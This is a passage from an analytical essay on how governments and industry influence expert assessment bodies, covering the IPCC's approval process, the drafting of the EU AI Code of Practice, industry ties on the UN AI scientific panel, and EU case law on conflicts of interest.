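These disputes were reported because somebody thought them notable, so they are weak evidence of how a typical sentence changes. The ecologist Katharine Mach and her colleagues studied how policymaker summaries changed through review and approval. According to Carnegie Science, the text generally grew but could shrink on highly politically sensitive issues. Changes before the approval session mostly made the text clearer and more rigorous. During the session, governments tended to ask for more examples and for points relevant to policy. In the one summary that the researchers followed all the way through, most revisions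 came before the session.

The IPCC's consensus rule helps explain why most text can survive while contested subjects lose sentences. Suppose that one firm objection from any of 120 governments is enough to remove a sentence. If each government independently has a 0.01% chance of objecting to an uncontroversial sentence, the sentence has about a 99% chance of surviving. If the chance of an objection rises to 1%, survival falls to 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30%. In practice, objections cluster among allies, and delegates usually try new wording before dropping a sentence, but the rule still favours governments that want less said. Under the Oxford proposal for the UN, by contrast, 27 of 40 states would have to agree before they could change the experts' wording.

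### What governments owe a text they approved

Supporters of line-by-line approval think its benefits justify these losses. A minister can't easily dismiss the summary as the opinion of foreign academics when the minister's delegation agreed to every sentence. *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016) reports Mach's argument that the method "builds ownership of the science" among governments and researchers. Her co-author Chris Field called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Field had co-chaired the working group on impacts, so he knew the process well but was also defending his own work.

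The dispute over "adverse" slightly supports their view. The word was harder to remove because it had already been approved, and later delegates can hold one another to approved text.

But approving a summary can be a weak commitment. Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C in October 2018. At the UN climate talks two months later, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to "welcome" the report, and the meeting only "noted" it. They had agreed that the summary represented the science, but that did not oblige them to endorse the report in a negotiation, let alone act on it.

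Government approval may also make some subjects difficult to assess. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that governments will grudgingly accept a warning that their plans are too weak, but that a body they control will struggle to judge whether their past policies worked. It adds that the IPCC finds it just as hard to criticise its own earlier work, which suggests that government control is only part of the problem.

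### Whether the IPCC understates the danger

Pouget and colleagues mention, but do not test, an accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. One test is to compare the approved summary with the authors' draft and the chapters. If governments are responsible for the optimism, the draft and chapters should contain more worrying estimates than the summary. If the estimates are already low in the chapters, the optimism has to come mainly from the authors or the research they reviewed.

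The cases above give the accusation only limited support. The 2014 charts were about which countries produced the emissions, Finland's sentence was about the cause of climate change, and the Saudi comment of 2021 was about the remedy. All three bear on who should act and how, not on how severe the damage will be. The attempt to remove "adverse" did concern the damage, but it failed.

Scientists can understate a risk without any pressure from governments. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out the possibility that ice would flow into the sea faster in future, because the scientists thought that published research gave no sound basis for estimating the effect. The next assessment included an estimate and raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres. Governments approved both summaries line by line, so a change in the science explains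 the increase better than a change in politics does.

The IPCC has also overestimated warming. In 1990 it projected about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow, but the world has since warmed by closer to 0.2°C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the IPCC had assumed.

The sea-level decision is one of the choices Douglas described, since authors who leave out a danger they cannot quantify are more likely to miss a real threat. Some readers of the 2007 figures may have thought 59 centimetres was the worst case, although the summary stated what the range excluded.

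Comparing drafts cannot rule out government influence, because authors may write cautiously from the start if they expect governments to object. Governments also agree on the outline and nominate many of the authors, and they have the most reason to use these powers on subjects that will matter in negotiations. To detect these effects, researchers would have to compare IPCC chapters with reviews of the same research by scientists who did not need government approval.

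### Control of the timetable

Governments can also weaken a report by delaying it. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of progress every five years, and the second ends in late 2028. Many governments want all three reports of the seventh assessment in time for it. Others want more time, and the IPCC has been unable to set a schedule since January 2024.

In October 2026, governments met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree for the sixth time. They did reduce the choice to four timetables, as set out by Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*:

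| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

All four options would deliver the physical science report by May 2028. The disagreement is over the timing of the reports on impacts and mitigation, which matter more to arguments about who should pay and who should cut emissions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the loudest supporters of publishing those two reports after the stocktake.

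Climate Analytics (2025) lists China and South Africa, as well as oil exporters, among the countries that opposed an earlier proposal. Some governments say they need more time to review the reports, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)*. A ministry with two climate specialists will struggle more than one with fifty to read three huge drafts in quick succession. And even the fastest option would deliver two of the reports after the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. But a government that only wants to keep inconvenient findings out of the stocktake can give the same reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive it has.

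The dispute then spread to funding, because some countries objected to budgets that seemed to favour one timetable. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session reports that governments met online in early December, agreed a partial budget for 2027 and put off the decision on the timetable again. The chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could all appear in 2028 only if governments settled the schedule by the end of 2026. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections would make an online meeting difficult, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to take part.

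### When a government leaves

The United States has stopped taking part in the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that in early 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time, and that it nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and gave the IPCC no money that year. NASA also ended the contract for staff who supported the working group on mitigation. In January 2026 the US government announced that it was leaving the IPCC. The IPCC replied that participation remains open to every UN member, even one that has announced its withdrawal.

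The seventh assessment still has fifty-five authors from American institutions, because bodies other than the US government could nominate them. Universities in the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC have observer status, which lets them nominate experts directly, and philanthropists have helped to pay for travel. The observer route that is open to industry has thus also let American scientists keep contributing to the IPCC when their government did not want to take part.

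US funding is harder to replace, as the country has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, or roughly $67 million. While it is absent, the United States also has no say in the wording of summaries, which removes one possible source of pressure. But supporters of government approval would expect a government to find a summary easier to ignore if it never agreed to it.

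### Governments with a stake in AI

A rule that keeps AI company employees off a panel would not stop a government from making the companies' argument. Suppose the panel's draft states that a leading model gives novices real help towards a biological weapon. The developer's home government may want its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or its army may use the model. If governments approve the text, that government's delegates could ask for "may give some help" instead, and the company might not even need to suggest it. Company and government interests are especially hard to separate in the case of Saudi Aramco, which belongs largely to the Saudi state.

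An AI body that wants government approval could publish its review comments, as the IPCC does, and add two protections that the IPCC lacks. Delegates who negotiate the text could publicly declare their interests, as the experts would. The experts could also publish their own summary before the governments meet, so that anyone could see what the negotiations changed. These protections would not remove national interests, but governments would have to pursue them more openly.

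Approval also takes time. The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. On that schedule, an AI assessment begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be finished between late 2027 and late 2029, and its early chapters would describe models that few people still used. Drafting and expert review take up some of this time, so dropping government approval would not by itself make an annual report possible. But 195 governments could hardly negotiate a summary line by line every year and still give small countries time to read the draft.

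Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. Governments would help to produce a broad one at the UN over several years, and independent scientists would write a narrower one each year on the risks of advanced AI. The UN chose instead to make its annual panel independent of states. That removes the governments' veto over wording, but an independent panel still needs funding for its meetings. The IPCC nearly had to halt much of its work in December 2026 because governments could not agree on a budget, although the scientists' findings were not on the agenda.

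## Whether influence finds another way in: AI bodies since 2024

The EU and the UN have each asked independent experts to write about AI's risks, with opposite rules on whether industry can help write. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft a Code of Practice for the companies that make general-purpose AI models. Companies could comment but not draft. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, several of whom work for such companies. Both cases are recent, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from campaigners, anonymous participants and opinion articles.

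### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary and sets out how providers can comply with the AI Act. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) point out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way, which takes more work. Most of the Code is risk management, because it tells companies what to do. But the drafters also had to judge which risks were serious enough for a mandatory list.

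Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that the thirteen experts gathered comments from about 1,000 participants through plenary sessions and workshops. This arrangement looked much like a scientific panel with a very large advisory forum, except that providers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups.

The fullest account of the process is *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The groups counted nearly 400 approved organisations. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops. The other 350 or so could not attend.

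In the large meetings, participants submitted questions through an online tool and voted on one another's, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Participants told the campaigners they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said officials told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

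Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, because other organisations outnumbered providers by more than ten to one overall, but providers could talk to the drafters in much smaller meetings.

A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops reserved for providers. The workshops were defensible, because the drafters needed to ask companies how they test before writing rules on testing. Withholding the minutes, if that happened, is harder to defend, because the other participants could not answer arguments they had not heard.

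In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati made a more serious allegation: that in the last weeks of drafting, the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a retired Commission director and Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a think tank, so both may have good contacts. But their article is an opinion piece that cites no documents and gives no dates for the meetings.

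### What changed between the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory describes several changes that companies had wanted:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk, which providers must assess | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Data that a provider obtains from others | Check it for copyright problems ("due diligence") | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
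| Copyright infringement | A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

The third draft required providers to consider the risk of discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

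Companies also resisted external evaluation of their models. A participant from an AI governance non-profit said this resistance was nothing compared with the fight over copyright. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Companies may therefore have put more effort into protecting themselves from authors' lawsuits than into avoiding independent testing.

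The best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for it to be moved to the optional list, and the drafters moved it there in the third draft. The companies made the request in confidential papers for EU member states, whose representatives on the AI Board would have to approve the Code along with the Commission. Governments may have carried the companies' argument to the drafters, much as oil-producing states argue for oil companies' interests at the IPCC. The US mission to the EU also objected to the Code in a letter to the Commission, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving it.

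### Why a changed text is weak evidence

When a draft moves towards a company's position, the company may have pressured the drafters, or it may have been right. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Simple software can also discriminate against job applicants, so a careful lawyer could conclude that discrimination does not meet this definition. Another lawyer could reply that a powerful model might spread the same bias across thousands of employers, and that the definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. If the drafters found the first argument better, they learned something from Google and Microsoft, even though the companies had a financial reason to make it.

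Counting the changes that companies asked for doesn't show whether drafters gave way to pressure. Suppose companies make 20 requests, 10 of which point out real mistakes in the draft. Drafters who judge requests only on merit accept those 10. Drafters who give way to pressure regardless of merit might also accept 10, of which about five would point out real mistakes. Either way, a campaigner comparing the drafts will find 10 changes that match companies' requests.

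To distinguish the two cases, somebody has to judge the requests on their merits, including those the drafters refused. It would also help to know whether the drafters accepted equally good requests from civil society less often. The campaigners concentrated on requests that succeeded, so their evidence cannot show how often companies' requests were refused. Written answers to every comment, like those the IPCC publishes, would allow a fairer count.

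The lobby papers mostly argued that the Code went beyond the AI Act, discouraged innovation or reversed the burden of proof on copyright. Companies could have made these arguments in public without revealing secrets. A company may need a private meeting to explain how its unreleased model behaves in tests, but the value of that technical knowledge does not justify making the other arguments in private.

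Companies also had leverage that they would lack over a scientific panel, because a voluntary code looks like a failure if no leading company signs it. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU measured the Code's success by its signatures, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

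A scientific panel that depends on companies to volunteer test results might soften the wording of its findings to keep their goodwill, even if it is free to publish findings they dislike. The EU panel has less reason to do this, because the Commission can demand documents on its behalf.

### Who summarised the comments

The Commission hired three organisations to support the drafting: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies the Code would regulate. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Google, Meta and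 Microsoft.

These ties are public, but the consultants' role is less certain. Insiders said the consultants managed relations with stakeholders, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone declined to say which tasks it did. If the insiders are right, the consultants' work mattered, because thirteen people cannot read everything that hundreds of organisations send them. Whoever summarises the comments can play down an objection without altering the draft, and a rule on the drafters' independence does not prevent that.

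In May 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint about Wavestone and Intellera to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected the contractors because its tender conditions ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the work. The Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

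Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, was more cautious. He told the campaigners that the Commission has wide discretion over consultants and that ties are not automatically a conflict. But he thought these ties could compromise the consultants' work, and that it was important to know whether the consultants had declared them.

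### Company employees on the UN panel

The UN instead separates risk assessment from risk management, as the Red Book did. At the launch of the panel's first findings, recorded in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Bengio said that the panel assesses evidence while the Global Dialogue discusses policy, because mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. The UN does not separate experts from stakeholders, and company employees help write the assessment.

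The number of members with company ties depends on what counts as a tie. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives short biographies, which suggest these groups:

- Four work for large US technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Savarese is also a professor at Stanford.
- Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops a model called GigaChat.
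- Six others founded or run technology firms. They include Román Orús, who co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang, who founded the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba and now directs a research laboratory.

That is 11 of 40 members on the widest count. The EU's ban on jobs with AI providers would have excluded at least the first four.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep disclosing them. It excludes employees of the UN system but not employees of AI companies, and allows up to two members with the same affiliation, so Google could have had two seats.

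The resolution does not specify who reviews the disclosures, when a member must withdraw from a discussion, or whether the public may see what members declared. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments could not agree on detailed working rules and left the panel's leaders to write them. He also reports that governments widely agreed the panel should be independent of large technology companies. They disagreed much more about its independence from governments, and developing countries wanted governments to be more closely involved.

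In a press release, the United Nations (2026) called the members "independent of any government, company or institution". This describes the formal capacity in which they serve, as each has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. But a member who keeps that promise can still have a salary or shares that could influence them, and the members' page has no declarations of interests that would let readers judge their independence.

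### Signs of influence in the UN panel's text

Much of what the panel wrote is unwelcome to AI companies. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that companies largely design the tests of their own models and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" and points to the independent testing of medicines and aircraft as an alternative. It also warns that a few firms hold too much power. Company employees either agreed with these passages or failed to keep them out.

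But readers cannot see what the panel left out. The co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said at the launch that 40 people who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim. She called the findings "the minimum we all agree on". The text describes only a broad consensus, in which members need not endorse every point. A single company employee could block a warning only if everyone had to agree, and the panel does not say how many objections it takes to remove a sentence.

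A box on open-source AI calls it "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape" and lists successful models that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. The reference for GigaChat is a post by Sberbank's technology unit. All three companies employ panel members. The box also warns that nobody can recall such a model after release and that criminals may misuse it, so it is not purely promotional. Still, public declarations and a record of who drafted each passage would let readers check whether employees wrote about their employers' products.

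Critics have found other faults that have little to do with company employees. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He thinks it hides the people who design and train these systems, and notes that it departs from earlier definitions by the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. A simpler explanation than company influence is that 40 people from different fields needed a short definition, though the wording might suit companies. Elsewhere the panel blames human decisions, stating that many choices about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms".

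In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) suspect a different bias. They ask why the panel gave so much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, and less to the everyday harms of existing systems. These priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose its topics. If they are right, the strongest influence on the agenda came from academics, who would have stayed on the panel even if stakeholders had been moved to a separate advisory forum.

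### Donors, staff and developers' evidence

The General Assembly told the UN to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to give more, on condition that the UN makes the contributions public. The United Nations' preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. It gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. Tucker and colleagues call this an awkward list for a panel that warns about wealthy countries and technology firms holding too much power, but they say it is not evidence of capture.

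The panel also depends on UN staff. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies. Tucker and colleagues see the office's own policy goals as a reason for a stricter barrier between its staff and the panel's scientific work. The panel already has some protection, because its editing and drafting assistants come from UN University and answer to the panel on content, and no UN official reviews or approves its findings.

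The larger problem is the source of the evidence. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models, then relies heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" about what AI can do. This is only partly fair. The panel's chart of benchmark scores uses data from Epoch AI, a non-profit, and its estimate of how fast AI agents are improving matches work by METR, a non-profit that tests models. But METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so the criticism partly applies even to studies that no developer wrote.

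The panel's treatment of biological weapons suggests that seats for company employees did not solve this problem. The panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but said it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions" about the size of the risk. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta may know of unpublished uplift studies, but they owe their employers confidentiality, and the General Assembly asked the panel only to synthesise existing research. At the launch, Ressa said that outsiders still get only what developers choose to share, and called for independent evaluators to have their own access.

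The panel had little time to look further. It first met in March 2026 and published in July, and Ressa said the members wrote the text in about a month and a half. The panel may consult outside experts informally, and it plans wider consultation before its next annual report, which is due for a meeting of the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page. If the panel asks companies for evidence, publishing the questions and answers would show whether the companies cooperated.

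### Five proposed reforms

Tucker and colleagues want five changes. The first three are for the panel itself, and the last two are for governments and the UN:

1. Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions when members disagree.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberations, the evidence received and the answers to expert comments.
3. Present competing scientific views where members disagree, and state how confident the panel is in each finding.
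4. Publish all members' declarations of interests and the size and terms of all donations. Create a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal and attention to balance in drafting teams.
5. Pool donations so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The fourth would do the most about company employees. Recusal is more practical on the UN panel than on one that studies only dangerous models, because the UN panel also covers subjects such as health, farming and the neglect of smaller languages. Tadesse, for example, could help assess AI for African farmers and stay out of a discussion about testing Microsoft's models. Nickel studies the alignment and governance of advanced AI at Meta, so the panel would lose much more of his expertise if he recused himself.

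Publishing meeting records has a disadvantage that Tucker and colleagues do not discuss. An employee who would criticise her company in a private meeting may keep quiet if her managers can read the record. Summaries that leave out names would reduce this risk, but would also make it harder to see whether members defended their employers. Publishing the declarations and the answers to comments avoids most of this problem.

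The third could give companies more space in the text, as could the Oxford proposal's rule on reporting all credible positions. But readers would at least see the disagreement, and the panel could state how strong each side's evidence was.

None of the five would remove company employees or create an advisory forum. The United Nations University (2025) had urged scientific bodies to draw on private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. The UN panel drew on them by giving seats to company scientists, which makes conflicts harder to avoid.

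The critique discloses ties of its own. Dignum served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the critique has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The critique therefore discloses more about its authors' connections than the UN panel's findings disclose about its members'.

### Forums that are too late or too large

The EU's advisory forum could not influence the Code of Practice, because the Commission did not appoint it until June 2026. By then the Code was almost a year old, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models had applied for ten months. The Commission had also written the detailed rules for the scientific panel, and the amendments to the Act came only a month after the forum's appointment. The panel started just as late, so neither the stakeholder body nor the scientific one existed when the drafters were choosing the risks for the mandatory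 list.

Companies could make themselves heard without a forum, through the provider workshops, their contacts in national governments and, if Nemitz and Oueslati are right, private meetings with officials. The delay hurt smaller organisations more because they have fewer other ways to be heard. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms have more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined.

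A forum can also be too large for a useful conversation. If all 179 members of the EU forum spoke at a two-hour meeting, each would have about 40 seconds, too little time for an engineer to explain why an uplift study may have missed a danger. The Code's plenaries had the same problem, and the detailed discussion with companies took place in the workshops. The EU forum could avoid this by using small groups with mixed membership and publishing their minutes. If it doesn't, officials who need a technical answer will probably call a company.

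The Global Dialogue is an even weaker source of technical advice. It meets for at most two days a year and includes every UN member state. The UN panel has said that it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and is ready to accept new tasks from governments, so stakeholders there may influence what it studies next. But the panel also wants more continuous discussion. The United Nations' preliminary report describes "platforms for structured dialogue" between leading developers, governments and scientists as critical, and suggests that the UN could host one. The panel evidently still needs to talk to companies, even though eleven of its members have company ties by the widest count.

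### A forum that could rival the panel

A forum can cause the opposite problem if its members are so prominent that governments listen to it instead of the scientists. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has convened an AI for Good Global Commission whose members include AI company executives. The General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue back to back with the ITU's annual AI for Good summit in Geneva. ITU staff also help the scientific panel's secretariat, so the same agency supports the panel and convenes the executives.

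Oweke describes UN agencies as competing for shrinking donations and for authority over AI. This gives an agency a reason to promote its own commission, and well-known executives attract ministers and journalists. The panel is at a disadvantage in this competition because it is not allowed to recommend policies. If the panel reports that nobody can yet rule out that AI could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and a group of executives recommends voluntary testing in the same week, a minister who needs a plan may adopt the executives' advice and ignore the uncertainty the panel reported.

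Executives are also a poor substitute for the industry members that supporters of a forum have in mind. A chief executive can commit a company to sharing data, which an engineer cannot, but probably doesn't know the practical details of an uplift study. A commission could help the panel by persuading companies to release such studies and let their engineers answer questions about them. But it would compete with the panel if it published its own view of how dangerous the models are.

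## Whether separation makes conclusions more accepted

Courts, governments, companies and the public can each reject a panel's conclusions, and they don't all care about the same things. European judges have given the strongest support for keeping people with company ties off a panel. The governments that fought over the newest international panels argued mostly about other matters. The evidence on the public comes from experiments on research and advice in general, and none tested an advisory forum.

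### A rival's investigator on the expert group

In 2018 the French company D & A Pharma applied to sell Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence, in the EU. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises the European Commission on such applications through a scientific committee, which gave a negative opinion in October 2019. The company asked the committee to reconsider. The committee consulted a specially assembled group of experts but did not change its opinion, and the Commission refused the application in July 2020.

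D & A Pharma went to court and argued, among other things, that two of the experts had conflicts of interest. One was the principal investigator for a European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence. The other was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. A lower EU court dismissed the case in 2022, partly because D & A Pharma could not point to anything biased that either expert had said. The Court of Justice of the European Union set that judgment aside in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024).

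The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people and companies to impartial treatment by EU bodies. The subjective part of impartiality concerns whether a decision-maker is actually prejudiced. The objective part requires the body to offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about bias, so a company can win a case without showing that anybody was biased.

The Court of Justice gave several reasons for applying this test to the experts. Their group's opinion could determine what the EMA advised and, through that advice, what the Commission did. Any member, not only the chair, could sway the discussion. Because the group met in confidence, a company could never prove what a particular expert had contributed. Finally, issuing a joint opinion does not cancel the influence one member had on the discussion that led to it.

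The EMA's policy had let a principal investigator discuss the "relevant medicinal product" as long as the investigator left before the final deliberations and vote. The judges held that this was not enough when the group was re-examining a rival drug, because the investigator's sponsor could gain a lot from a refusal. They applied the same reasoning to consultants. Their ruling is stricter than the American College of Chest Physicians' rule, which let specialists with conflicts help interpret the evidence.

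The EMA may still relax its standards somewhat to get scarce expertise, but it may not use its wish for a large pool of experts as a pretext for weak restrictions. A year earlier, the same court had also protected academics by correcting a lower court that treated experts from a university hospital as if they were employees of a drug company (IEU Monitoring, 2023).

ICCL cited the Hopveus case when it warned the Commission about court challenges. The principle supports ICCL, but the judges overturned the refusal of Hopveus for a different reason. In its published guidelines, the EMA had promised to consult its standing group on psychiatry if an applicant asked in good time, but the committee assembled a new group instead. The judges also did not settle whether AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals, finding only that the lower court had not examined the question properly.

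According to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024), the ruling immediately led the EMA to annul advice on the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab that its neurology group had given three days before the judgment, and this delayed the drug's approval. A legal commentary on Lexis+ says the ruling is likely to cause problems for rare diseases, where there are few qualified experts and most of them work with the industry. Similarly, few people know how to test advanced AI models, and most of them work with the AI industry.

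### What the ruling means for decisions about AI models

Suppose the EU's AI panel issues an alert about a model, and the Commission relies on the alert when ordering the developer to restrict the model. The developer then discovers that one panel member has been advising a competitor. Under the 2024 test, the developer could ask the judges to annul the order without showing that the member had argued for the alert.

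The Commission could reply that one member among 60 matters less than one in a small group of experts. That argument might work for an ordinary member, but it would be much harder to make about the rapporteur, because the other members depend on the rapporteur's summary of the confidential studies.

The ruling also affects recusal inside the AI panel. If an expert declares an interest in a rival developer, barring them only from voting now looks risky. It is safer to keep them out of the discussion too, and to hear from them, if at all, as a witness whose evidence goes on the record.

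Conflicts involving rival companies are likely to come up often in AI risk assessment because there are only a handful of leading developers. An academic who consults for one of them has a tie to a direct competitor of nearly every company whose model the panel might examine. The EMA's policy assumed that a conflict matters less when many products compete, because the possible gain is spread among many companies, and it reserved its special restrictions for cases with only one or two rivals. The judges did not decide whether this was too lax.

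The simplest lesson from Hopveus is that officials must follow their published procedure. The AI panel's procedure for requesting company documents has many steps, and a developer's lawyers may find it easier to prove that a step was skipped than that there is doubt about impartiality.

None of this helps the UN panel or the *International AI Safety Report*, because their findings aren't binding and so give a company no decision to challenge. The judges also didn't ask whether the experts were right about Hopveus, and a group without conflicts of interest might also have advised against it. The legal case for separation is that it helps a decision survive a challenge, which doesn't show that the science behind the decision is accurate.

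The request for the stricter rule also came from a drug company. Companies that want seats for their own scientists may still object to seating a competitor's scientists, so giving each of these companies a seat could produce more complaints than giving them none.

### The chemicals panel and its observers

In June 2025, governments meeting in Uruguay created the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, a counterpart to the IPCC. Member governments sit in its plenary and appoint an Interdisciplinary Expert Committee, which leads the scientific work. In Down To Earth's *UN countries form global science panel on chemical pollution*, a lawyer who followed the talks for an environmental group says the panel is not designed to assess the risks of particular chemicals. Companies therefore have less at stake with the panel than Monsanto had at IARC.

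Groups disagree about what should follow from manufacturers holding much of the data. *International negotiations*, by the European chemical industry's trade association Cefic, says industry delegates' active participation is vital because of the industry's technical expertise and the data it generates. IDDRI (2025), a French policy institute, reports that civil society groups saw manufacturers' hold on the data as a reason for strict rules on conflicts of interest. These groups were also worried about the growing number of oil and petrochemical representatives at environmental talks.

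A policy brief from Stockholm University describes work by scientists from 36 institutions who identified more than two dozen tactics for countering evidence or promoting an industry's version of it. The brief recommends barring experts with conflicts of interest from the panel's decisions and core work, while letting them contribute as observers. It also recommends that independent auditors check whether the panel follows its own policy. Few of the bodies described so far have such auditors. One scientist quoted in UBC IRES's *Scientists Flag Conflicts of Interest Ahead of UN Plastic and Chemical Talks* compared chemical companies to the tobacco industry and wanted the UN to keep out their "hired guns".

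The comparison with tobacco goes further than the brief's own proposal of observer status, which would let a company chemist correct a mistake about how a plant works but not write the conclusion.

One of the hardest questions in the talks was whether observers could watch the expert committee. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 17 June 2025* (2025), several governments feared that observers would politicise the committee's science, and one delegate noted that the IPCC's Bureau is closed to observers. Another answered that a similar committee, which reviews long-lasting pollutants under the Stockholm Convention, routinely admits them.

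Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) describes the compromise. Non-governmental organisations, which in UN practice include trade associations, may observe the committee without voting or blocking consensus. But the plenary can decide how the committee's chair may invite them, so their access depends on the procedure that governments adopt, and a narrow one would restrict both environmental groups and industry. SETAC's *The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel for Chemicals, Waste and Pollution is Born* notes that member states can nominate people with technical expertise to the committee itself, so a company scientist might still join that way.

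Governments did not agree on a conflict-of-interest policy in Uruguay and passed a draft on to the panel's first plenary. IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) shows how much of the draft was still in dispute. IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic pollution, wanted experts to declare interests from the past four years as well as current ones. It opposed limiting declarations to "significant and relevant" interests, because experts would then judge their own conflicts. It also wanted the panel to publish the declarations and the outcome of any investigation.

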